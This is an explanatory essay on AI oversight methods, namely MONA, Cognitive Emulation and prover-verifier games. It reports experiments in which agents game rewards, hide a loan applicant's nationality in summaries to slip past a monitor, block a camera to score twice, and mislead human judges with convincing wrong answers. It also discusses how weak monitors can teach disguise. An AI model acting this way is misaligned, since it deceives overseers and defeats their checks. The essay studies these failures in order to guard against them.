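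That is a fair defence, but it shows how much MONA depends on the overseer's mild preference. In the worked example, MONA picks thorough tests because of a difference of 0.1. If both kinds scored 1.0, training would favour neither and the agent would keep whatever habits it started with. If the overseer preferred easy tests, MONA would teach the agent to write them. Ordinary RL also counts the 0.4 that easy tests add to the code score, so it would pick thorough tests only if the overseer's score for the tests counted more than four times as much as the score for the code. In the experiment it counted a tenth as much, which gave the agent a strong incentive to write easy tests under ordinary RL.

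The loan experiment dealt with hidden reasoning. The same model read an invented loan application, wrote a summary of the relevant facts and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The team arranged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 point for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

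Under ordinary RL, the agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the wording of the summary without mentioning it. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality on each application, and the agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

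The experiment shows that rewarding a final decision can produce hidden reasoning in an earlier step, with or without pressure from a monitor. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so mentioning it earned a reward, but the agent still encoded the information without stating it. The team thinks the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

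The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The team set approval to the reward a well-behaved agent could expect from each position, then added varying amounts of random error to imitate a worse overseer.

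With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it did well without hacking at some horizon. The team also started MONA training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent unlearned this. This rules out the possibility that MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack.

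Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of colluding but always drifted back to honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The team called the results inconclusive and attributed this to the learning set-up. Ordinary RL evidently doesn't find every hack that would increase reward, even when its designers expect it to.

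### How much the overseer may know

MONA works only if approval comes from the overseer's judgment and not from what happens afterwards. The team tested this by changing the source of approval in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had the copy make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to take nationality into account. Training was still myopic, but the reward again depended on results.

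There are many positions between a pure judgment and a measured result. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of constructing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. If the delivery company's planner proposes to lease a second depot, the manager could decide how much she approves in any of these ways:

1. She imagines taking over the job herself once the depot is leased, and approves if having it would help her. She can't reward any idea that she would not know how to finish.
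2. She predicts how useful the depot will be if the planner carries on, without seeing what the planner does next. The team expects this often to be the right choice, since people can judge plans that they could not carry out.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The forecasters may see that the depot will lead to a high reward without telling her that the reward comes from a trick.
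4. She finishes the job herself, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and approves according to the result. The planner could then learn to choose actions that nudge her into completing a hack without realising it. The frozen copy in the loan experiment failed in this way.
5. She lets the planner finish the job in a simulation and looks at the result. This excludes only those hacks that depend on something the simulation leaves out.
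6. She lets the planner finish the job in reality, and calculates her approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary RL would. MONA then is ordinary RL and has no benefit.

The forecasters in the third option complicate the idea that scalable oversight widens what humans can see. A more powerful predictor lets the agent use more strategies, but it helps the manager only if it reveals what she would object to, which takes more than predicting the reward correctly. MONA's developers later made the same point about accurate simulators, arguing that information about the future should reach the agent only through what a trusted person can imagine and approve of.

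The ranking is mostly a prediction, because the team tested only a few points on it. They left it to others to find out which construction best balances safety and creativity.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, examined the data that the DeepMind team had released. The agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary RL and in none under MONA, where it did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original contrast, but they come from the original training runs, not an independent repetition.

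The approval in those MONA runs was calculated from ideal behaviour, so the same method couldn't be used for a task whose right solution nobody knew. Heath replaced the calculation with a learned overseer made of two simple statistical models. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with this overseer, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

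Heath interprets this result cautiously. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. With more training, it might learn to do the task properly or to block the camera. One of the overseer's two models had also learned from examples what hacking looks like, an advantage that MONA is supposed to do without. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to build an informative overseer than of how safe a learned overseer is.

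### Long steps and lost reward

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could write ten good tests and then produce code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. This code would pass every test without solving the problem. The team discouraged it by penalising long programs. Flattery can also be a single-step hack, because a chatbot can earn a high rating by agreeing with the user in one reply.

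Lindner argued on AXRP that single-step hacks are at least easier to detect and fix. An agent with ten steps has far more ways to trick an overseer than an agent with one, and it can move gradually into situations that people don't understand, where they are more likely to trust the numbers. The argument holds only if the steps are short enough to judge, and the right length depends on the agent. A turn of conversation or a single request to a website is a natural step for a weak system, but a strongly superhuman one might do something disastrous in a single message. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm, but admit that nobody knows how small that is for strongly superhuman systems.

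Developers can also compromise between MONA and ordinary RL by counting rewards over a fixed number of steps, perhaps five, and using approval to account for anything later. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but made hacking more common. In versions of the environment where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. In practice, developers won't know how complicated the simplest hack is, so they would have to guess a safe horizon cautiously.

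An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition score lower on the measured reward than one trained with ordinary RL. It can still do better work if the reward is a flawed measure, as in the test-writing experiment. But if the reward measures the right thing, a lower score means worse performance, and MONA would probably never have found a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert onlookers took for a blunder.

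Farquhar and colleagues called MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of early 2025 and advised against using it. They thought developers should improve their monitoring instead, since they could still notice most reward hacking and change the reward before it did serious harm. Consistent with that advice, METR's staff could still recognise GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in 2026. But Farquhar's team did not expect monitoring to be enough indefinitely. They compared using a weak monitor as a training signal to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. If ordinary RL punishes an agent whenever a scanner catches it sending malicious code, the agent may learn to disguise the code. They therefore thought MONA could be useful before systems become much more capable, if a developer cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures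 and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

It may be hard to tell when that time has come. One critic pointed out that MONA helps most when nobody can see the hacking, and that a developer who sees no hacking has little reason to accept a weaker system. The critic would have put the effort into other work, guessing that most AI systems that laboratories use for safety research would not have such invisible hacks. A developer would need some other reason to switch, such as evidence from an artificial environment where the right answer is known.

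### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo argued against this line of research in 2020. He thought judging actions by their predicted consequences would make training much harder without clearly improving safety.

Myopic training makes the overseer's job harder because she must judge each action before seeing its results. Suppose an agent sends an email to a customer. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent if the customer is delighted, and training passes the credit back to the email. Under myopic training, she has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Ngo concluded that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognise a won game. He thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move.

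He also showed that myopic training is less distinctive than it looks. For any approval scores, some set of ordinary rewards makes an agent trained with ordinary RL prefer the same actions. The ordinary reward for an action is its approval score minus γ times the best approval score available at the next step. In the software example, with γ at 1, the reward is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 for easy tests and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for thorough tests. The code scores stay the same. Easy tests now lead to a total of 0.9 and thorough tests to 1.0, so ordinary RL picks thorough tests too.

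The algebra is right, but it is little help in choosing a training method. Calculating the new rewards requires the approval scores, and it is simpler to train on those directly. Developers who use ordinary RL would be far more likely to add up the original scores, and the agent would then write the easy tests. The equivalence also assumes, as Ngo acknowledged, that the agent can't influence the training process, but an agent that writes its own tests can.

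A related reply at the time, from one defender of myopic training, was that a small mistake in a reward can make disastrous behaviour score well, but a small mistake in approval probably won't, because the overseer would have to look at a disastrous action and approve of it. The defender's example was a program that earned points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circles. Ngo doubted that this would carry over to agents that find new strategies, since nobody knows in advance how good a move in a new strategy is.

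Ngo was also sceptical that agents would learn to tamper with their rewards by accident. He thought modifying a training process's code would be so difficult that an agent would do it only if it already intended to, and by then its goals would be largely fixed. MONA's experiments count somewhat against this view. Under ordinary RL, agents came across easy tests and blocked cameras through trial and error, then learned to rely on them. But the team had put these tricks within easy reach, and Ngo was considering a much harder kind of tampering, so the experiments don't settle the matter.

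Ngo's central objection was that an overseer who looks ahead can be manipulated by what she imagines. He described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, so that it can't manipulate anyone in a single step. It plans a bestseller that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, she imagines the propaganda, is swayed by it and gives the paragraph a higher rating. If she can't predict it in detail, the propaganda can't sway her, but she also can't reward any plan whose success depends on details. Ngo thought this would rule out most engineering, because an overseer can't approve of a particular bolt months before the rocket needs it unless she can foresee what the bolt is for.

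MONA's developers concede much of this, since their theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its approval. Lindner made a more modest claim on AXRP, that under MONA the first step of a long hack has to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest step. A superhuman system might be able to make it look that good, but training would not specifically push it to prepare the hack, and the odd strategies an agent finds by default will mostly look bad to people. That seems right for the camera and the tests, where the first step was visibly strange. It is less reassuring for the novel, because a book with propaganda in it can have an excellent first paragraph.

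The bolt may be less of a problem than Ngo suggested, because Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it. The agent could then say what the bolt is for. But the explanation is part of the step being rated, and they acknowledge that allowing it makes single-step hacking more likely. An agent that can persuade an engineer to accept an unusual bolt may also be able to persuade her to accept a useless one.

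Another way to reduce the handicap is to let the overseer watch the whole episode before rating each action. Ngo called this semi-myopia and noted that it is more open to manipulation. Semi-myopia resembles the less safe options on MONA's list, and the loan experiment suggests that his concern was justified.

Much therefore depends on how capable the overseer is compared with the agent. The defender expected her to stay ahead because other AI systems would help her through iterated amplification or debate. An agent could then be far better than any person while remaining less capable than its aided overseer. Ngo had also been assuming a more capable overseer and was still not convinced. He said the answer would depend on what really happens during amplification. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano encountered are one reason to doubt that such help will always keep her ahead.

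## Cognitive Emulation: AI kept within the range of human thinking

An overseer who approves an AI agent's actions in advance may be unable to keep up if the agent becomes much more capable than she is. Developers could avoid this problem by building only systems that think roughly as humans do and have roughly human abilities. Conjecture, a London start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The company called such systems CoEms and wanted them to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

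Factored cognition and MONA limit a system to what people can judge, whereas Conjecture wanted to limit the system's abilities themselves. Conjecture called its own proposal naive and described the resulting systems as a step towards a solution. People would use them to speed up research on controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) before anyone deployed a dangerous system.

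### The parts of the proposal

An older idea for human-like AI is to scan a brain and simulate its neurons. People might trust the copy because they trusted the scanning, but its workings would be as hard to understand as a brain's. Conjecture wanted to emulate reasoning instead, in a form that people could follow directly. It would accept either a neural network or ordinary code for a piece of reasoning, as long as the piece did what a person's reasoning would do and nothing unexplained happened in the background.

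At the delivery company, such a planner would work like an experienced dispatcher, grouping parcels by district, estimating how long each round takes and moving parcels when a driver's hours run over. It might still need a neural network to read customers' handwritten notes. Conjecture calls this kind of computation "Magic", because it works well but nobody knows how. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which protects against certain memory errors unless a programmer marks a section of code as "unsafe". If a parcel went to the wrong house, the engineers would know to check the note reader first.

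Conjecture also wanted developers to know a system's limits in advance. Developers usually train a model and then find out what it can do, and users were still discovering new abilities in OpenAI's GPT-3 long after its release. A system built from parts people understand should be more predictable. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023), in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, doubted that understanding would be enough. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at 30. The same problem would arise with any CoEm that keeps learning.

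The last part is a test of whether CoEms could replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or greatly changing how it behaves. A CoEm dispatcher would pass if the manager could question it, overrule it and give its half-finished schedule to a colleague. The planner behind the opaque schedule would fail, because nobody at the depot could take over from it.

### Why laws and firms might need human-like systems

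The company can give a dispatcher its keys and fuel card because it knows roughly how much harm she could do with them. She can work on only one schedule at a time, her colleagues can follow what she is doing, and she wants to avoid prison. Her contract doesn't mention these facts, but it would give the company little protection without them.

Conjecture argued that laws and regulations rest on similar assumptions. It said they would fail to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, because nobody can ensure that it stays within the assumed limits. A CoEm would stay within those limits by design, so people could direct it through existing institutions. Conjecture's point was that people have long experience of how other people go wrong and how to limit the damage, not that humans are inherently safe.

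Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, extended the argument to accountability. They imagined a handwritten Facebook program with a line that makes posts by members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line, identify the people responsible and clear everyone else. If a neural network had the same effect, there would be no such line, and the company could blame the algorithm. A regulator could still measure the effect and fine the company but could not tell it what to change, and the company's engineers might not know either.

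One weak point is the assumption that existing institutions direct people well. Wei Dai objected in a comment on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose leaders don't behave like film villains. Another commenter replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than in Victorian times. Institutions probably manage a single dispatcher better than they manage a large corporation, and thousands of CoEms working together would be more like the corporation.

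It is also unclear how much the argument depends on human-likeness. Leahy and Alfour cite aircraft and nuclear reactors as dangerous technologies that engineers have made very safe, but neither works like a person. Regulators can control them because engineers can predict how they will behave, so institutions may need predictability rather than human-likeness. Human-likeness would then matter mainly for systems that plan and negotiate, because people have far more experience with one another than with any other kind of planner or negotiator.

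Conjecture's design would remove some of what makes people governable. The company said institutions also assume human emotions, culture and an instinct for self-preservation. Yet it expected that developers could leave out most emotions, values and desires, so that users could direct a CoEm to any task. A CoEm with no desires wouldn't fear prison or hope for promotion. The law would have to act on its owner instead, as it does with machines, and the owner would need to understand the CoEm well enough to be responsible for what it does.

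### Losing influence to systems people understand

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a broader challenge in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they rely on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over enough of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, while competition pushes institutions to replace more people.

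This could happen even if every system were perfectly understandable. Suppose the delivery company replaces its dispatchers, then its clerks and finally its managers with CoEms that all pass the swap test. Anyone can still read the schedules and see why each van goes where it does, but the dispatchers can no longer strike for better pay. If most firms do the same and the city comes to rely on taxes from their profits, its government also depends less on the residents' goodwill. The swap test may speed this up, since a system passes only if the company can carry on as usual without the person it replaces.

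One commenter on Conjecture's proposal had raised a similar worry in 2023, arguing that building more human-like minds would add brainpower to the economy but leave economic, social and political dynamics unchanged.

Conjecture partly answered this in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), promising to keep humans "in the driver's seat" by letting users read and edit the reasoning and by involving a person in building each new component. This gives influence to a system's users, but the dispatchers who lost their jobs are not among them. Conjecture also intended the systems to help the world through a dangerous period, and people would lose less influence if that period were short. Leahy and Alfour's later roadmap makes this defence harder because it presents CoEm as the end point of their work and as a way to enjoy AI's economic benefits within existing institutions.

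The steering argument therefore also requires that the people who understand the systems still have the power to insist on changes. A comprehensibility ceiling can't give them that power. It might help them see that they are losing influence while they can still vote to tax or restrict the systems, which is a real advantage over losing it to systems nobody can follow.

### Whether the systems would stay within human limits

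Some commenters on Conjecture's proposal doubted that human-like reasoning would be understandable. One, an amateur chess player rated about 1400, said he looks only a few moves ahead. Most of his ability, he said, comes from an intuition he built up by solving puzzles and playing many games, and he can't explain it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, was the first AI he had seen that seemed to play the way he does.

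Conjecture's aims of emulating human thinking and minimising Magic conflict, because much human intuition is Magic, as Conjecture had already acknowledged. A faithful emulation of a good chess player would contain a lot of Magic. A program with very little might resemble Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Engineers could explain its rules, but it examined around 200 million positions a second, which is not how humans play. Conjecture mentions Deep Blue to illustrate a different drawback, which is that it took far more specialised human work than AlphaZero and was much weaker.

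Nobody knows where the upper limit of human ability lies either. Another commenter pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, in which the 2 in 20 is worth ten times the 2 in 2. Someone who could read Einstein's mind but knew no classical mechanics would have understood nothing in it. A system could therefore think like a human and still be impossible for the people in charge of it to understand.

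Speed and copying pose a more immediate problem. A thousand CoEms running at a thousand times human speed would do a million person-years of work every year. If a court took two years to hear a case against them, each copy would have the equivalent of 2,000 years to prepare. Even if every copy reasoned exactly like a person, the group would not have the limits on speed and number that courts take for granted.

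Conjecture could respond by applying the swap test strictly. A dispatcher who produces 10,000 schedules an hour would overwhelm the colleague who checks them, so swapping her in for a person would change how the depot works. One critic reported hearing from someone at Conjecture that the systems were meant to be safe at human speed. The critic replied that a single human-level system at human speed offers little that a company couldn't get by hiring someone, while a thousand fast ones would be a completely different system. There are useful options in between, such as a hundred CoEms working at normal speed for less than a hundred people would cost, but someone would have to decide where to set the limit.

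Leahy accepted that users could remove the limit. In an interview quoted in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023), he said he expected that a CoEm could be made superhumanly intelligent simply by changing variables, and that "then you're screwed". Conjecture's original proposal says that CoEms would keep systems out of dangerous territory, but a footnote corrects this to say that they would allow the user to do so. The company hoped to replace the risk of an AI having the wrong goals with the risk of a person misusing one. That might be an improvement, but the ceiling would hold only as long as the people who control the settings kept it in place.

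### What the systems were for, and the problem of rivals

Conjecture's proposal called for using CoEms to make rapid progress on epistemology, the study of knowledge, and on formal methods for controlling superintelligence. In the interview, Leahy gave "doing science" and "running a company" as examples of what CoEms might do. He also said he would use them to create enormous economic value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. Conjecture would work with governments and intelligence services to keep the systems secure.

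The *Response* objects that outsiders could hardly tell a system locked away like this from any other secret AI, so they would have to take Conjecture's word that it was safe. Other developers might also copy the design without the precautions once they knew it worked.

The plan depended on finishing before somebody built a dangerous system by ordinary means. Conjecture conceded that its path was slower, and rivals did not have to take it. One commenter estimated that the work would take 10 to 15 years, while dangerous AI might be only five years away. The commenter thought a determined effort might take two or three years, but would need hundreds or thousands of people and perhaps billions of dollars. These estimates may not apply to Conjecture's plan, because the commenter seems to have been describing something closer to brain simulation. Another objection was that researchers had tried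 for decades to build intelligence from understandable parts before deep learning overtook their approach.

All of this was hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, saying that other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One commenter asked why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI secret. Conjecture didn't fully explain its reasoning, but a way of combining modest parts into a capable general system could presumably help its rivals too.

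Orpheus16 and NicholasKees asked for an example of a CoEm experiment, and asked how developers would minimize Magic and whether the plan required governments to ban rival methods. Leahy replied in March 2023 that Conjecture would answer the community's questions in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked in the thread whether the answers were still coming, and nobody replied there.

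### From Cognitive Emulation to cognitive software

By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour were describing Conjecture's work as "cognitive software". They meant programs for tasks that someone could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern, but that ordinary code can't handle. CoEm was the last of the five phases in their roadmap.

The first phase was Tactics, a platform on which a complete program could be one line asking a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. The second was CTAC, a language between programming and prompting, which they called an early proof of concept. These tools could make a system's reasoning easier to arrange and inspect, but the language model answering each request was still opaque.

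The third phase dealt with combining many small programs while keeping the whole understandable. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system by other researchers in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People can read the programs, and early ones such as "craftChest" are sensible. But later in the same run, Voyager wrote "mineFiveCoalOresV2", the kind of narrow, repetitive program that makes a large collection hard to follow.

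In the fourth phase, Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach the opaque model itself one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it had concluded from each and undo anything they didn't intend. Ideally they would start with an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. They said such a model was too expensive to build, so they were working on ways to adjust existing ones. They reported significant progress but published no results with the roadmap, and they left their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day".

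The roadmap also addressed the problem of rivals more directly, by assuming that society would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. It referred readers to a separate policy plan for how that might happen. If governments enforced such a choice, Conjecture would no longer have to beat rivals while using a slower method.

In April 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website were from December 2024, and two of them were tutorials on using Tactics to build simple games and apps. Leahy led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. A newsletter by gcoleman86, *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, dates the move to March. It is unclear whether anyone at Conjecture is still working on CoEm.

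Conjecture does not appear to have published a test of a CoEm system, or a design detailed enough for anyone else to build one. We therefore have no direct evidence of how much capability developers would give up by keeping to the human-level limit, or whether they could enforce it. The swap test would be a natural first test, because a company could replace one member of a working team and see whether the others had to change how they worked.

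## Prover-verifier games and the cost of checkable answers

Conjecture wanted to restrict how an AI thinks, but a looser version of the comprehensibility ceiling lets a system reach its answer by any route, as long as a weaker judge can check the result. Prover-verifier games train models to meet that condition. A strong model, the prover, writes correct solutions in its "helpful" role and convincing but wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. A weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. The hope is that solutions a weak model can check will also be easy for people to check.

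Prover-verifier games descend from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies what a limited checker can learn from a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Anil and colleagues adapted them to machine learning in 2021. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried them on language models and were the first to measure the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give checkable answers.

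### Correctness, completeness and soundness

A prover is correct if it always gets the right answer. Completeness means the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

To put this in symbols, let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution to it, and z any solution at all. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. The following must hold for every x and z:

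- Correctness: c(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Completeness: if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

Under the definitions in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete. Kirchner and colleagues had made correctness part of completeness, so a prover that was sometimes wrong could not count as checkable, even if the verifier caught every mistake. They also required soundness only against provers from the same family of models. No real network satisfies any of these conditions perfectly, so researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

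The function c checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as correct. The training is therefore a form of outcome-based supervision, with the verifier's rating added to the score.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

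In each round, the team first trains the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, using an equal number of each from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. The team then trains the prover on a separate set of problems. The prover's instructions randomly assign it to be helpful, which means writing correct solutions, or sneaky, which means writing incorrect ones. It writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and the team subtracts the batch's average score from each score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it suits the assigned role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1.

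Suppose four solutions score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that the average is 1.5. The rewards in each role would be as follows.

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In this example the helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct answer that the verifier scores low than for an incorrect answer that it scores near the middle. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two prover roles seemed to settle quickly into different styles, which would let the verifier score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. Some of the legibility tax may therefore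 come from the choice to put convincingness first.

After the prover's turn, its new solutions go into the verifier's next set of examples, and both models restart from their original state. A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which the sneaky prover claimed in the first round that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is now right, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

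### What checkable answers cost

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover on correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became close to gibberish, though they still ended with the right number. Paid judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

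Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, the judges became faster and more accurate. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. This evidence is fairly solid because it rests on nearly 16,000 judgments by about 75 people. But training the prover to be checkable made it less accurate. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

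A 20-point loss in accuracy can still be worth accepting if people act only on answers they have checked. Suppose, using invented rates, that judges catch half of the wrong answers from the more accurate model and 90% of those from the checkable one. Out of 100 problems, the first model gets 20 wrong and judges miss 10 of those errors, while the second gets 40 wrong and judges miss 4. The second model therefore solves fewer problems but also leaves fewer undetected mistakes. If the catch rates were close enough, the more accurate model would solve more problems and leave fewer undetected mistakes.

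Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. The figure also comes from a single measurement on one set of fairly easy problems. The method requires problems with known answers and subjects in which people can put their reasons into words. Most people, for example, recognise a friend's face at once but could not write a justification that a stranger could check.

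The verifier also has to be the right size. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover wrote padding about "useful concepts" and gave 385 dollars as the total in the problem about Shawna's father. When the two were the same size, the prover did well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, while a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Developers who use a small model as a stand-in for people would have to find the size that leads to text people can follow, and that size could change as provers improve.

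### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite an illegible solution as a clear one. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A translator received each solution and wrote a checkable version with the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. The verifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

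The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation, so on these figures the legibility tax almost disappears. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, got only 22.3% right.

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. In the older version, the prover had to write its checkable solution without first reasoning about the problem, and Kim and Lee concede that this may be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

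Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a reader can spot a mistake in it. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and in those cases the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. The translation is then useful only if the verifier, or a person, rejects the argument. High accuracy after translation doesn't show how often that happens.

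Even a perfect translator would change what the ceiling covers. Suppose the delivery company's planner finds the opaque schedule, and a translator sets out the routes, drivers' hours and fuel bills clearly enough for the manager to confirm the 20% saving. The method that found the schedule is still opaque, and she still can't adapt the schedule herself when the bridge closes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) looks for the conditions under which people can have this kind of "verifiability without transparency".

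That is usually enough for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof is valid no matter how someone found it. It works less well for a decision that nobody can verify in advance, such as leasing a second depot. Kim and Lee reward the translator for reaching the solver's conclusion, not for giving the solver's reasons. If the solver chose the depot because of a flaw in its scoring, the translator could defend the choice with reasonable arguments about traffic and rent that had played no part in it. An overseer who wanted to know the real reason would have to read the solver's own reasoning, and training for correctness alone does not reward the solver for keeping that reasoning readable.

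### Answers that only seem clear

A person can feel that they understand an answer and still be wrong about it. Kirchner's game trains a sneaky prover to make errors look sound. In a pilot with only ten human judges, the judges became worse at catching its mistakes as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

Many developers train chatbots on human ratings, which could unintentionally have a similar effect. They collect people's judgments of a model's replies, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and use RL to train the first model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes replies better or only more convincing. Judges had three minutes to assess an answer to a question about a long story,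 or ten minutes to assess a program.

After training, the judges approved the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, the judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests the judges tended to try.

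Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the model that supplied the rewards was not given the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. When they switched to a newer model and gave both models the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges.

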